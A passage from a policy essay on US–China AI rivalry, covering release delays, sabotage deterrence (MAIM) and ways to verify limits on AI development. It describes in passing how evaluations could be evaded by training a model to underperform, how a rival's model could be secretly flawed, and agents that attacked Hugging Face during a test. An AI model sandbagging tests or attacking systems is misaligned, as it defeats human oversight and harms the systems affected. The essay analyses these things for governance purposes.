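| Three months | 3.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Six months | 6.5 months | 14.5 months |

The middle row follows from IFP's estimate. Without any copying, Chinese models would be 13 months behind the American models now on sale, so they would be seven months behind if those models came out six months later. If copying again halved the gap, 3.5 months would remain. The bottom row is right only if the older American models would be almost useless to Chinese laboratories. That seems unlikely to last, because the further Chinese models fell behind, the more they could learn even from an old American one.

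A delay would therefore probably shrink the United States' lead in released models, but it would keep or extend its lead in what its laboratories have built. The laboratory lead matters more for military power, if the government can use unreleased models, while the lead in released models matters more for sales and for influence in countries choosing between American and Chinese AI.

The plan could fail if even one American company released its model early, because every Chinese laboratory could then copy it. The rule would therefore have to cover every American company. The plan would also make theft more attractive, since a Chinese company that stole an unreleased model would have it before American customers did. Such a theft would erase most of the hidden lead.

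Better defences against distillation would partly duplicate the effect of a delay, because a Chinese laboratory that can't copy American models loses little when they arrive late. If the defences worked perfectly, Chinese models would be 13 months behind before the delay and seven months behind after it, about the same as today's gap.

Delayed release also does little to reduce the danger from models still inside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a later release would not have stopped them. A company could also use its unreleased model to speed up research, which would extend the American lead but increase the risk that Amodei wants to reduce. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, because models inside the laboratories still improve as fast as before.

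### How large a lead would be enough

Several people in Washington told Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever enough, the need to get further ahead could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

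Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, many Americans have suspected that China has some advantage that benchmarks don't measure. They therefore see its strengths in other areas, such as talent and the popularity of its open-weight models, as signs that it is catching up.

Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although a few famous researchers have returned to China. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Talent is still a Chinese strength. Over half of the world's leading AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

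Qian is similarly sceptical about data. Only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same text, which is mostly Western. This early training also matters less than it used to. By one estimate, its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing falls from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share used for later training, which needs specialised data, rises from 5 to 55 per cent.

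Recent American statements support Qian's explanation. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in July that China's progress with models such as Kimi K3 showed that the United States couldn't risk slowing down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Two months later Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). If American leaders treat both China's progress and their own lead as reasons to hurry, widening the lead won't by itself persuade them to slow down.

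People who want a wider lead can answer that it's possible to estimate how large it needs to be. A government that wants to slow down by a year needs a lead of about a year if China keeps its speed, and less if China slows too. Export controls and defences against copying also seem to be having an effect. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the new American rules could delay it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its foreign compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to Lin.

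Taking compute away from China would also make it easier for the United States to slow down without losing its lead. Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting chips abroad, according to the IFP estimate in Mint. If Chinese laboratories lost a quarter of their compute and found no replacement, the American advantage would rise from 16 to 1 to about 21 to 1. American companies could then use a quarter less compute and still have a 16 to 1 advantage. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have probably stockpiled Nvidia chips, and analysts told Lin that Huawei's systems could fill part of the gap by 2027.

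A wider lead also has risks. Bauschard warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American advantage as a "closing window", which would raise the risk of the preventive attacks that Katzke and Futerman fear. Qian points out that some people want to widen the gap by advancing American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

Congress could answer Qian's objection by setting the required lead in advance. For example, it could limit large training runs whenever the measured lead stayed above nine months for half a year. Officials would then find it harder to raise the requirement each time the country met it. But they would need a measure that both parties trusted, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

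### What the United States could achieve alone

American laboratories have the strongest models, so if they slowed down, the most dangerous new abilities would probably appear later everywhere. Chinese models tend to match American ones about six months later, which gives people time to prepare. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. If an American model turned out to be very good at hacking power stations, engineers would have roughly six months to repair the flaws it found before similar models were freely available.

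A unilateral slowdown could not make Chinese laboratories test their models properly, and it would probably be short. Slowing down until China caught up would give the United States six or seven months at present, or perhaps 13 or 14 if it stopped Chinese companies from following. Even the longer estimate barely reaches the low end of Amodei's "extra year or two".

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead would last. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a slowdown by both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first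 and believes companies can build it safely.

Lifland's plan depends on an agreement with Beijing, and measures that widen the American lead could make that agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.

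## Deterring a breakaway by threatening sabotage

If China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place, and the United States won't give up first place, fear of sabotage might still restrain them both. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. MAIM is a form of deterrence in which each state expects rivals to sabotage any attempt to seize AI supremacy. Wang had told Trump in January to win the "AI War", which is compatible with MAIM because the paper also recommends that the United States stay competitive.

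The United States and China would each have reason to threaten sabotage. Each would want to stop the other from building superintelligence alone, because the winner might overpower it or lose control of the system. Promises of restraint would offer little reassurance, since nobody could enforce them once one country had superintelligence. According to Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Russia may have an even stronger motive than China because it can't compete in AI any other way.

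The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They expect that a country could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one this way. A rival that saw it coming would respond in rising steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage it, for instance by corrupting a training run.
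3. Hackers openly attack its data centres.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the target a chance to back down, and they show that the attacker may go further. Delaney's list includes hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck electronics nationwide. He thinks the more extreme steps are much less likely.

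### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal combines a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that states will threaten and sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone plans it. The recommendation is that states should deliberately keep those projects open to attack and agree on rules that make the threats less likely to start a war. Critics complained that the paper blurred the two, and a reply on its behalf, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, conceded that the paper "could have been clearer".

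Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives his confidence in each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

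Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and small changes to them can alter the result considerably. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 51 per cent. Delaney points out that the claims also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight.

There is some evidence for the forecast. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have the job of spying on a rival's technology and preparing attacks on it, so they don't need a new doctrine to do so. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to consider whether it could strike Chinese data centres if China was about to reach AGI first. That March Iran,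 though already in a conflict with the United States, had bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

But if sabotage is the natural result of the rivalry, we should see more of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, asks in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why states don't already use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop each other's progress. The most likely reason is that their leaders don't yet believe superintelligence is close and would be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that beliefs can change, and that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but the forecast then depends on Chinese leaders changing their minds, and Chinese officials have so far shown no public sign of this.

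### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power dares attack because the other would destroy it in return. The two arrangements work quite differently, though.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What the threat would destroy** | The attacker's cities | The rival's AI project, at least to begin with |
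| **What sets it off** | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is close to a dangerous ability |
| **When the threatening state acts** | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| **Whether it must know who is responsible** | Yes | It must know whose project to attack, but the saboteur can stay anonymous |
| **Whether the state it hits can retaliate** | Only with what survives a nuclear exchange | Yes, with nearly all its forces |

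Wildeford and Delaney worry that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger and near-certainty that the response will work. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they meant the nuclear comparison mainly as a teaching aid. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which depend on acting first rather than retaliating.

That answer resolves some objections but strengthens another. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts" the logic of second-strike capability, which discouraged first strikes, by making first strikes part of the system. A government can avoid nuclear retaliation by not launching missiles, and it knows whether it has launched any. Under MAIM, a government's safety depends on whether its rival correctly understands what that government's laboratories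 are doing.

A state can try to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear retaliation.

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see each other's progress, recognise when it becomes dangerous, do enough damage to stop the project, and keep the conflict from spreading.

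### Seeing a rival's progress

Governments can watch for new data centres, chip purchases and growing demand for electricity. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that these are a poor guide to how close a country is to superintelligence. Much of the progress behind DeepSeek's R1, for example, came from better algorithms, which don't appear in satellite photographs. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Americans might mistakenly think it was racing to build superintelligence.

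Even a good intelligence agency will raise mostly false alarms when it is looking for a rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2 per cent chance of being close to a breakaway in any given year. If it is close, analysts notice nine times out of ten, and if it isn't, they wrongly sound the alarm one time in ten. Only about 16 per cent of their alarms would be correct. A government would want much better evidence before bombing anything, but waiting for it might mean acting too late.

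The two countries also can't monitor each other's AI progress equally well. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with weak security, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Chinese laboratories publish more, but could stop publishing just when their work became dangerous. Either government might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was.

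A spy who can measure a laboratory's progress can probably steal its methods too, so an operation meant to monitor a rival could also speed up a country's own AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow range of acceptable security, in which a laboratory is secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its model but open enough for a rival government to watch and sabotage the work.

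Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could help solve the problem, because a state could use it to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect, and it can't detect the violation until it has used the threat to get inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary espionage and add agreed inspections later. That might avoid the circularity, but the arrangement would be most dangerous at the start, when each side knows least.

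### Recognising the point of danger

A ban on fully automating AI research would be hard to enforce because companies are approaching full automation gradually, as Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its research suggest. A Chinese official would have to decide whether a share of 60 or 90 per cent was close enough, and whether the human supervisors were still doing anything important. An American company could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic that critics call "salami slicing".

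MIRI thinks the line also comes too late. A country that waits until a rival has fully automated its AI research has almost no margin for error. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because a model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. Even its developers can't reliably predict its abilities, and they can improve it considerably after its main training ends.

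Estimates differ on how much time a rival would have to intervene. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time. But a slower process would also make it harder to tell when it had become intolerable, and if it were slow enough, the rival could keep up and wouldn't need to attack. Delaney thinks the arrangement is most plausible when progress is fast enough to frighten China but slow enough for it to respond.

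Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe, and nobody has tested this by shutting down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory, whose pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down but are probably more careful as a result.

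Vagueness works in those cases partly because the forbidden act is easy to notice. A country knows when its electricity fails or a foreign jet enters its airspace, but it might not know that researchers in another country have handed their last important decisions to a machine. The power grid example also counts against MAIM, because the American threat that protects the grid might deter China from attacking a data centre.

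MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to act. But an early line would delay many harmless uses of AI, and both countries would have to give up projects they now regard as normal business.

### Doing enough damage

Frontier AI is currently vulnerable to sabotage because companies train their largest models in enormous data centres, which are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But much of that supply comes from Taiwan, so attacking it could start the war that both countries most need to avoid.

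Stopping a project is harder than damaging it. Engineers can go back to a saved copy if hackers corrupt a training run, and a company can move its work to another data centre if missiles destroy one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them, but never stopped them. Such games are weak evidence, but these results fit the other reasons to doubt that sabotage would stop a project.

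Hidden damage might achieve more than physical destruction. Delaney suggests that China could plant a secret flaw in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that American commanders wouldn't trust the model with anything important. That distrust would keep the United States from getting a decisive military advantage from the model.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that the incentives have a weakness, because a country that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Both lose the project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project costs 10 and superintelligence is worth 100 to the country that builds it. If the only penalty is losing the project, going ahead makes sense unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. If successful sabotage also does 50 of damage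 elsewhere, the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

This is why MIRI expects the threats to grow. A state can deter a rival by convincing it that its project will fail (deterrence by denial) or that retaliation would outweigh the benefits of success (deterrence by punishment). If sabotage can't guarantee failure, the state also has to threaten punishment, which means threatening to hit targets unrelated to AI.

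Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if the threats covered only the most dangerous ones. If it pressed on, other countries would learn something about its intentions. These benefits would slow a race and make it more visible, but they fall short of the assured malfunction that MAIM is named for.

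Even a successful delay might be too short to change the contest. Delaney's definition requires a delay of six months, which is about as long as the American lead, so an attack that only just met it would bring China roughly level. The United States would then have a reason to sabotage China's project, unless the two countries used the time to negotiate.

### Keeping the fight small

Because China is behind, it is more likely than the United States to attempt sabotage, but it has few options between a cyberattack and something that looks like nuclear war. Delaney notes that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether China's long-range missiles carried conventional or nuclear warheads. American officials would have minutes to decide which kind they were facing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the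 threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable.

Each side would also have reason to act before the other, and Rehman and his co-authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a government might decide to attack first because it expects its rival to attack once the rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. Mazarr adds that a country that finished its superintelligence before the attack came might be able to block it. The leader would then have a reason to hurry, and the follower would have a reason to strike early.

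Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right, and Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive war doesn't depend on MAIM either. But an announced policy can still add to the danger, because a president who has publicly promised to attack at a certain point will find it harder to wait for better evidence when an alarm comes.

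### Proposals to make it safer

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss their thresholds and explain how they would respond to particular developments. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure. An attack on such a site would be less likely to cause a wider war, but it would also be easier for a leader to order.

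Their advice against heavily protecting AI projects is harder to accept. It would leave American laboratories open to Chinese hackers while Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. A government that left its best models exposed would also be trusting its rival to destroy them rather than steal them. The reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay treats theft as another form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries, but that is unlikely to reassure many American officials.

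Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. Both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and harden its own projects, keep up in AI, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes stability through resilience, without disrupting American progress.

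The disagreement is largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects thousands of small, uneven advances, none of which gives either country complete dominance. If he's right, no moment would justify a preventive attack, and making data centres harder to attack would calm both sides. If Hendrycks is right about a sudden leap, a well-protected American project would look to Beijing like preparation for a breakaway, and a promise not to attack would offer little protection once that leap seemed close.

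Threats of sabotage alone seem more likely to give countries another reason to attack preventively than to end a race. They would do little while superintelligence looked distant, because companies could keep working just short of what would trigger sabotage. They would have the most effect near the end of the race, when the leader had the most reason to hide its work and hurry, and the follower had the least time to check whether an alarm was false. Threats could be more useful in support of an agreement with inspections, because a country considering a violation would know that others could detect it and respond. Until there is such an agreement, the two governments could discuss which AI projects would alarm them and keep data centres away from cities and military bases, without leaving their laboratories easy to attack.

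## Limits on AI development and how they could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Verification works best on things that inspectors can count, such as chips, but the dangers come from what models can do, which is much harder to measure.

### What an agreement could limit

The most common proposal is to limit the compute used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit, so companies could not train another model on that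 scale, though they could keep using the ones they had.

An H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the banned amount in 23 days. A company could try to hide a larger run by splitting it among several small data centres, or use better algorithms to get more from the permitted amount. The limit would also have to cover reinforcement learning and other later training, which now take much of the compute.

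Limits on the number or location of chips would make it harder to prepare secretly for a breakaway. The MIRI draft allows no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be kept together outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Under the American export rule of November 2026, a supplier may rent roughly 750 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, and these could do the same work in a month. A government could get round a chip limit by smuggling chips, by not declaring old ones, or by using gaming processors. The best gaming processors are nearly as capable as AI chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

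A limit on automated AI research would target the explosive acceleration that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague at the AI Futures Project, discussed several such measures in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). For example, a government could require companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and leave 20 per cent for research. But an AI agent writing software for a customer looks much like one writing it for the next model, so a company could disguise research as customer work. It could also evade a limit on automation by keeping a few human supervisors who approved whatever the agents proposed.

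Governments could instead limit specific dangerous abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of testing whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before a company may release it widely. This approach would leave most harmless AI unrestricted. A company could cheat by submitting a weaker model or by training its model to do badly on the test. Even without cheating, evaluators may miss an ability because the science of such tests is still young, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. As a compromise, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold that triggers audits of the model, its security and the company's management rather than a ban.

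### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could start counting chips there. They would record each chip's serial number as it left, check that it reached a declared data centre, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could do this immediately, without new technology, if governments let them in. VOA reported that the United States and its nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration have already promised to work together against the smuggling of AI technologies.

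Chips made in China would be harder to track. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American export records will therefore cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories. They would also need to check how many chips were faulty. If a factory made a million chips and claimed that 600,000 had failed when only 400,000 had, it could hide 200,000 good ones.

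Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. They could start with declarations, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks. Scher and colleagues propose checking the declarations against sales records, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1 per cent would be 200,000. A country that secretly gathered them all could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, though in practice the chips would belong to many different owners.

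### Finding large sites

The biggest American data centres now hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and use around a gigawatt of electricity, Chan told a House committee in April 2026. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and neither government needs the other's permission to look. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so China would have far more sites to check than the United States.

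Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they could easily miss a small one. With cooling, 1,000 H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Scher and Thiergart expect better results from tracking chips than from searching for secret data centres, partly because companies are learning to train one model across many sites.

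### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can work out how much computing it could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm how 7 million of those hours were used, the other 200,000 would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the amount the MIRI draft bans. If the same gap appeared three months in a row, the owner could have completed a forbidden run.

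The hard part is confirming those 7 million hours without reading the company's secrets. The Oxford report describes a method with four steps:

1. A device on the data centre's network turns each piece of data into a short code. Nobody can recover the data from the code, but any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The owner later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
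3. Computers there compare the data with the codes, so the owner can't substitute something harmless.
4. They run the other country's tests, for instance by repeating part of the declared training, and report only whether the work followed the rules.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it but a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for text answers to customers' questions, but not for the much larger streams of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

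### Devices in chips, and whistleblowers

A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. This method fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine near the server can then sign the number while the chip works somewhere else.

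Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. New features would take longer to introduce because Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, both governments would want proof that nothing else had been added to the chips, and the new chips would take years to replace the old ones. Devices outside the chip, such as the one that makes the codes, avoid much of this difficulty. They can be simple enough to make in older factories that both sides can inspect.

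Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and it can reveal forbidden research as well as hidden chips. If 500 people knew about a secret project and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be more than 99 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. But this assumes that people decide independently. A state that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could keep a much larger project secret. Whistleblowing might work better in the United States than in China, where the authorities have reportedly tracked the passports of DeepSeek's employees.

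### How ready the methods are

The ratings below combine the findings of the Oxford report, the RAND paper, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in factories and data centres | Could start now if governments admitted inspectors | Misses undeclared chips |
| Satellites and electricity records | Available now | Miss small sites and can't show what chips are doing |
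| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost ready | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Chips that report their location | Need better protection against tampering | A stolen key allows false reports |
| Network devices and a neutral data centre | Need months to several years of work | Nobody has tested them at scale against a determined state |
| New features inside chips | Several years away | Hard to prove that they have no hidden functions |

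Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months. That estimate now looks optimistic, because sixteen months later *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, still described methods of varying maturity that needed more research and testing. The agreement among the earlier papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher and Brundage each worked on more than one of them.

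AI weapons are the least promising case for limits that can be checked. The Oxford report rates rules on them as barely verifiable today and only somewhat more verifiable after five years, because an inspector would need to examine software inside secret military equipment. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

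### What the Cold War showed

The United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other, so they mostly limited what they could see. Their 1972 agreement on strategic arms covered missile launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with making such agreements politically possible.

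The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. That is a worrying precedent for AI, because AI research, like biological research, has many peaceful uses and doesn't need conspicuous buildings.

Verification also can't preserve an agreement that one side wants to leave. The New START treaty cut American and Russian launchers, but its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

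Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what AI inspectors could learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency can rely on a stable threshold, which AI inspectors would lack. It counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and new research doesn't reduce that amount. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI needs, and the amount falls every year.

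Small violations also mattered less in the Cold War. With thousands of warheads on each side, 50 hidden missiles would not have let either country win a war. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, one country could gain it through a single hidden project.

Another problem with limits, according to *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), is that a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and economic growth. Giving up missiles, by contrast, frees money for schools and hospitals.

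In one respect, AI should be easier to limit than nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo notes that a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and that a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. AI carries both risks, so each government has more reason to restrain itself than it had with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo prefers to compare an AI agreement to the Second World War alliance, in which American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project.

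### A moratorium treaty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a council that governed the treaty and could admit other powers. They would need nearly every other country to join, because Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest developers to catch up within a couple of years. The council would first try to stop violations with sanctions, and would disrupt the offender's AI projects if sanctions failed. The treaty could last for decades, until researchers had a record of reliably solving safety problems and governments had dealt with misuse and concentrated power.

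Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Washington would have to give up the American lead in AI. It would also have to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres and stop its companies from training better general-purpose models. Beijing would have to open its data centres and chip factories and accept that American companies would keep existing models that are better than China's. It might lose less than Washington in other ways, because much of its plan to spread AI through its economy could continue under the draft, which allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

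The draft may already be out of date. It limits training because it assumes existing models aren't dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive checks. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by August 2026, so that point may be close.

### Contain and Verify

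A former OpenAI researcher proposed a narrower approach called "Contain and Verify". He argues that coming first wouldn't make the United States safe, because China could still build the same thing later. If a Chinese AI could disrupt American nuclear command systems even occasionally, having an AI that could disrupt China's more reliably would do little to protect the United States. Under his proposal, each country would list the kinds of AI it wanted the other never to build, and each would prove that it wasn't building anything on the other's list. Both would also strengthen their defences so that a violation would do less harm.

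Under this approach, Washington would accept limits on its own most powerful systems, even while it leads, and Beijing would stop short of abilities that the United States may already be near. Neither would have to halt ordinary AI development. But the approach is harder to check than a compute limit, because proving that a country is not building a prohibited system means accounting for nearly all its chips. Its author called the methods for doing so badly understudied. He also thought China might yield only if the United States had a dominant lead, a lead that would give Beijing reason to fear the agreement.

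*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team, works out a similar idea in much more detail. The two countries would ban runaway automated research, publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. Superintelligence would then arrive in about 2040. Verification equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The team thinks something like this plan has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the plan happens.

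### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to build advanced AI together. A leading American laboratory would merge with a leading Chinese one. The merged laboratory would have enough money and chips to stay ahead of all others, and it would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they suggest that it have an American and a Chinese chief executive and that the two countries share control and tax revenue equally. Neither country could gain a military advantage from having the better model, because both would have the same one.

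A model is useless without chips to run it, so the two countries would also divide inference compute about equally. If this covered all high-end compute, the American share of the world's supply would fall from about 75 per cent to 45, on Kahl's figures, and China's would rise from 15 to 45. Washington would also have to abandon its chip controls. Beijing would have to put its best researchers in a company it only half controlled and trust that the Americans had no better model elsewhere.

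A joint laboratory is easier to verify than a ban, because each country would have its own people inside. The Oxford report rates pooled projects as verifiable today. But each country would still have to check that the other had no better laboratory in secret, which would take many of the inspections a treaty needs. Each would also own a copy of the AI that was the world's best AI researcher, which it could use to build a successor in secret. And unlike the other two designs, the joint laboratory wouldn't slow AI down. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful than two rivals in a hurry, but that would depend on how its owners ran it.

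### Hidden sites and better algorithms

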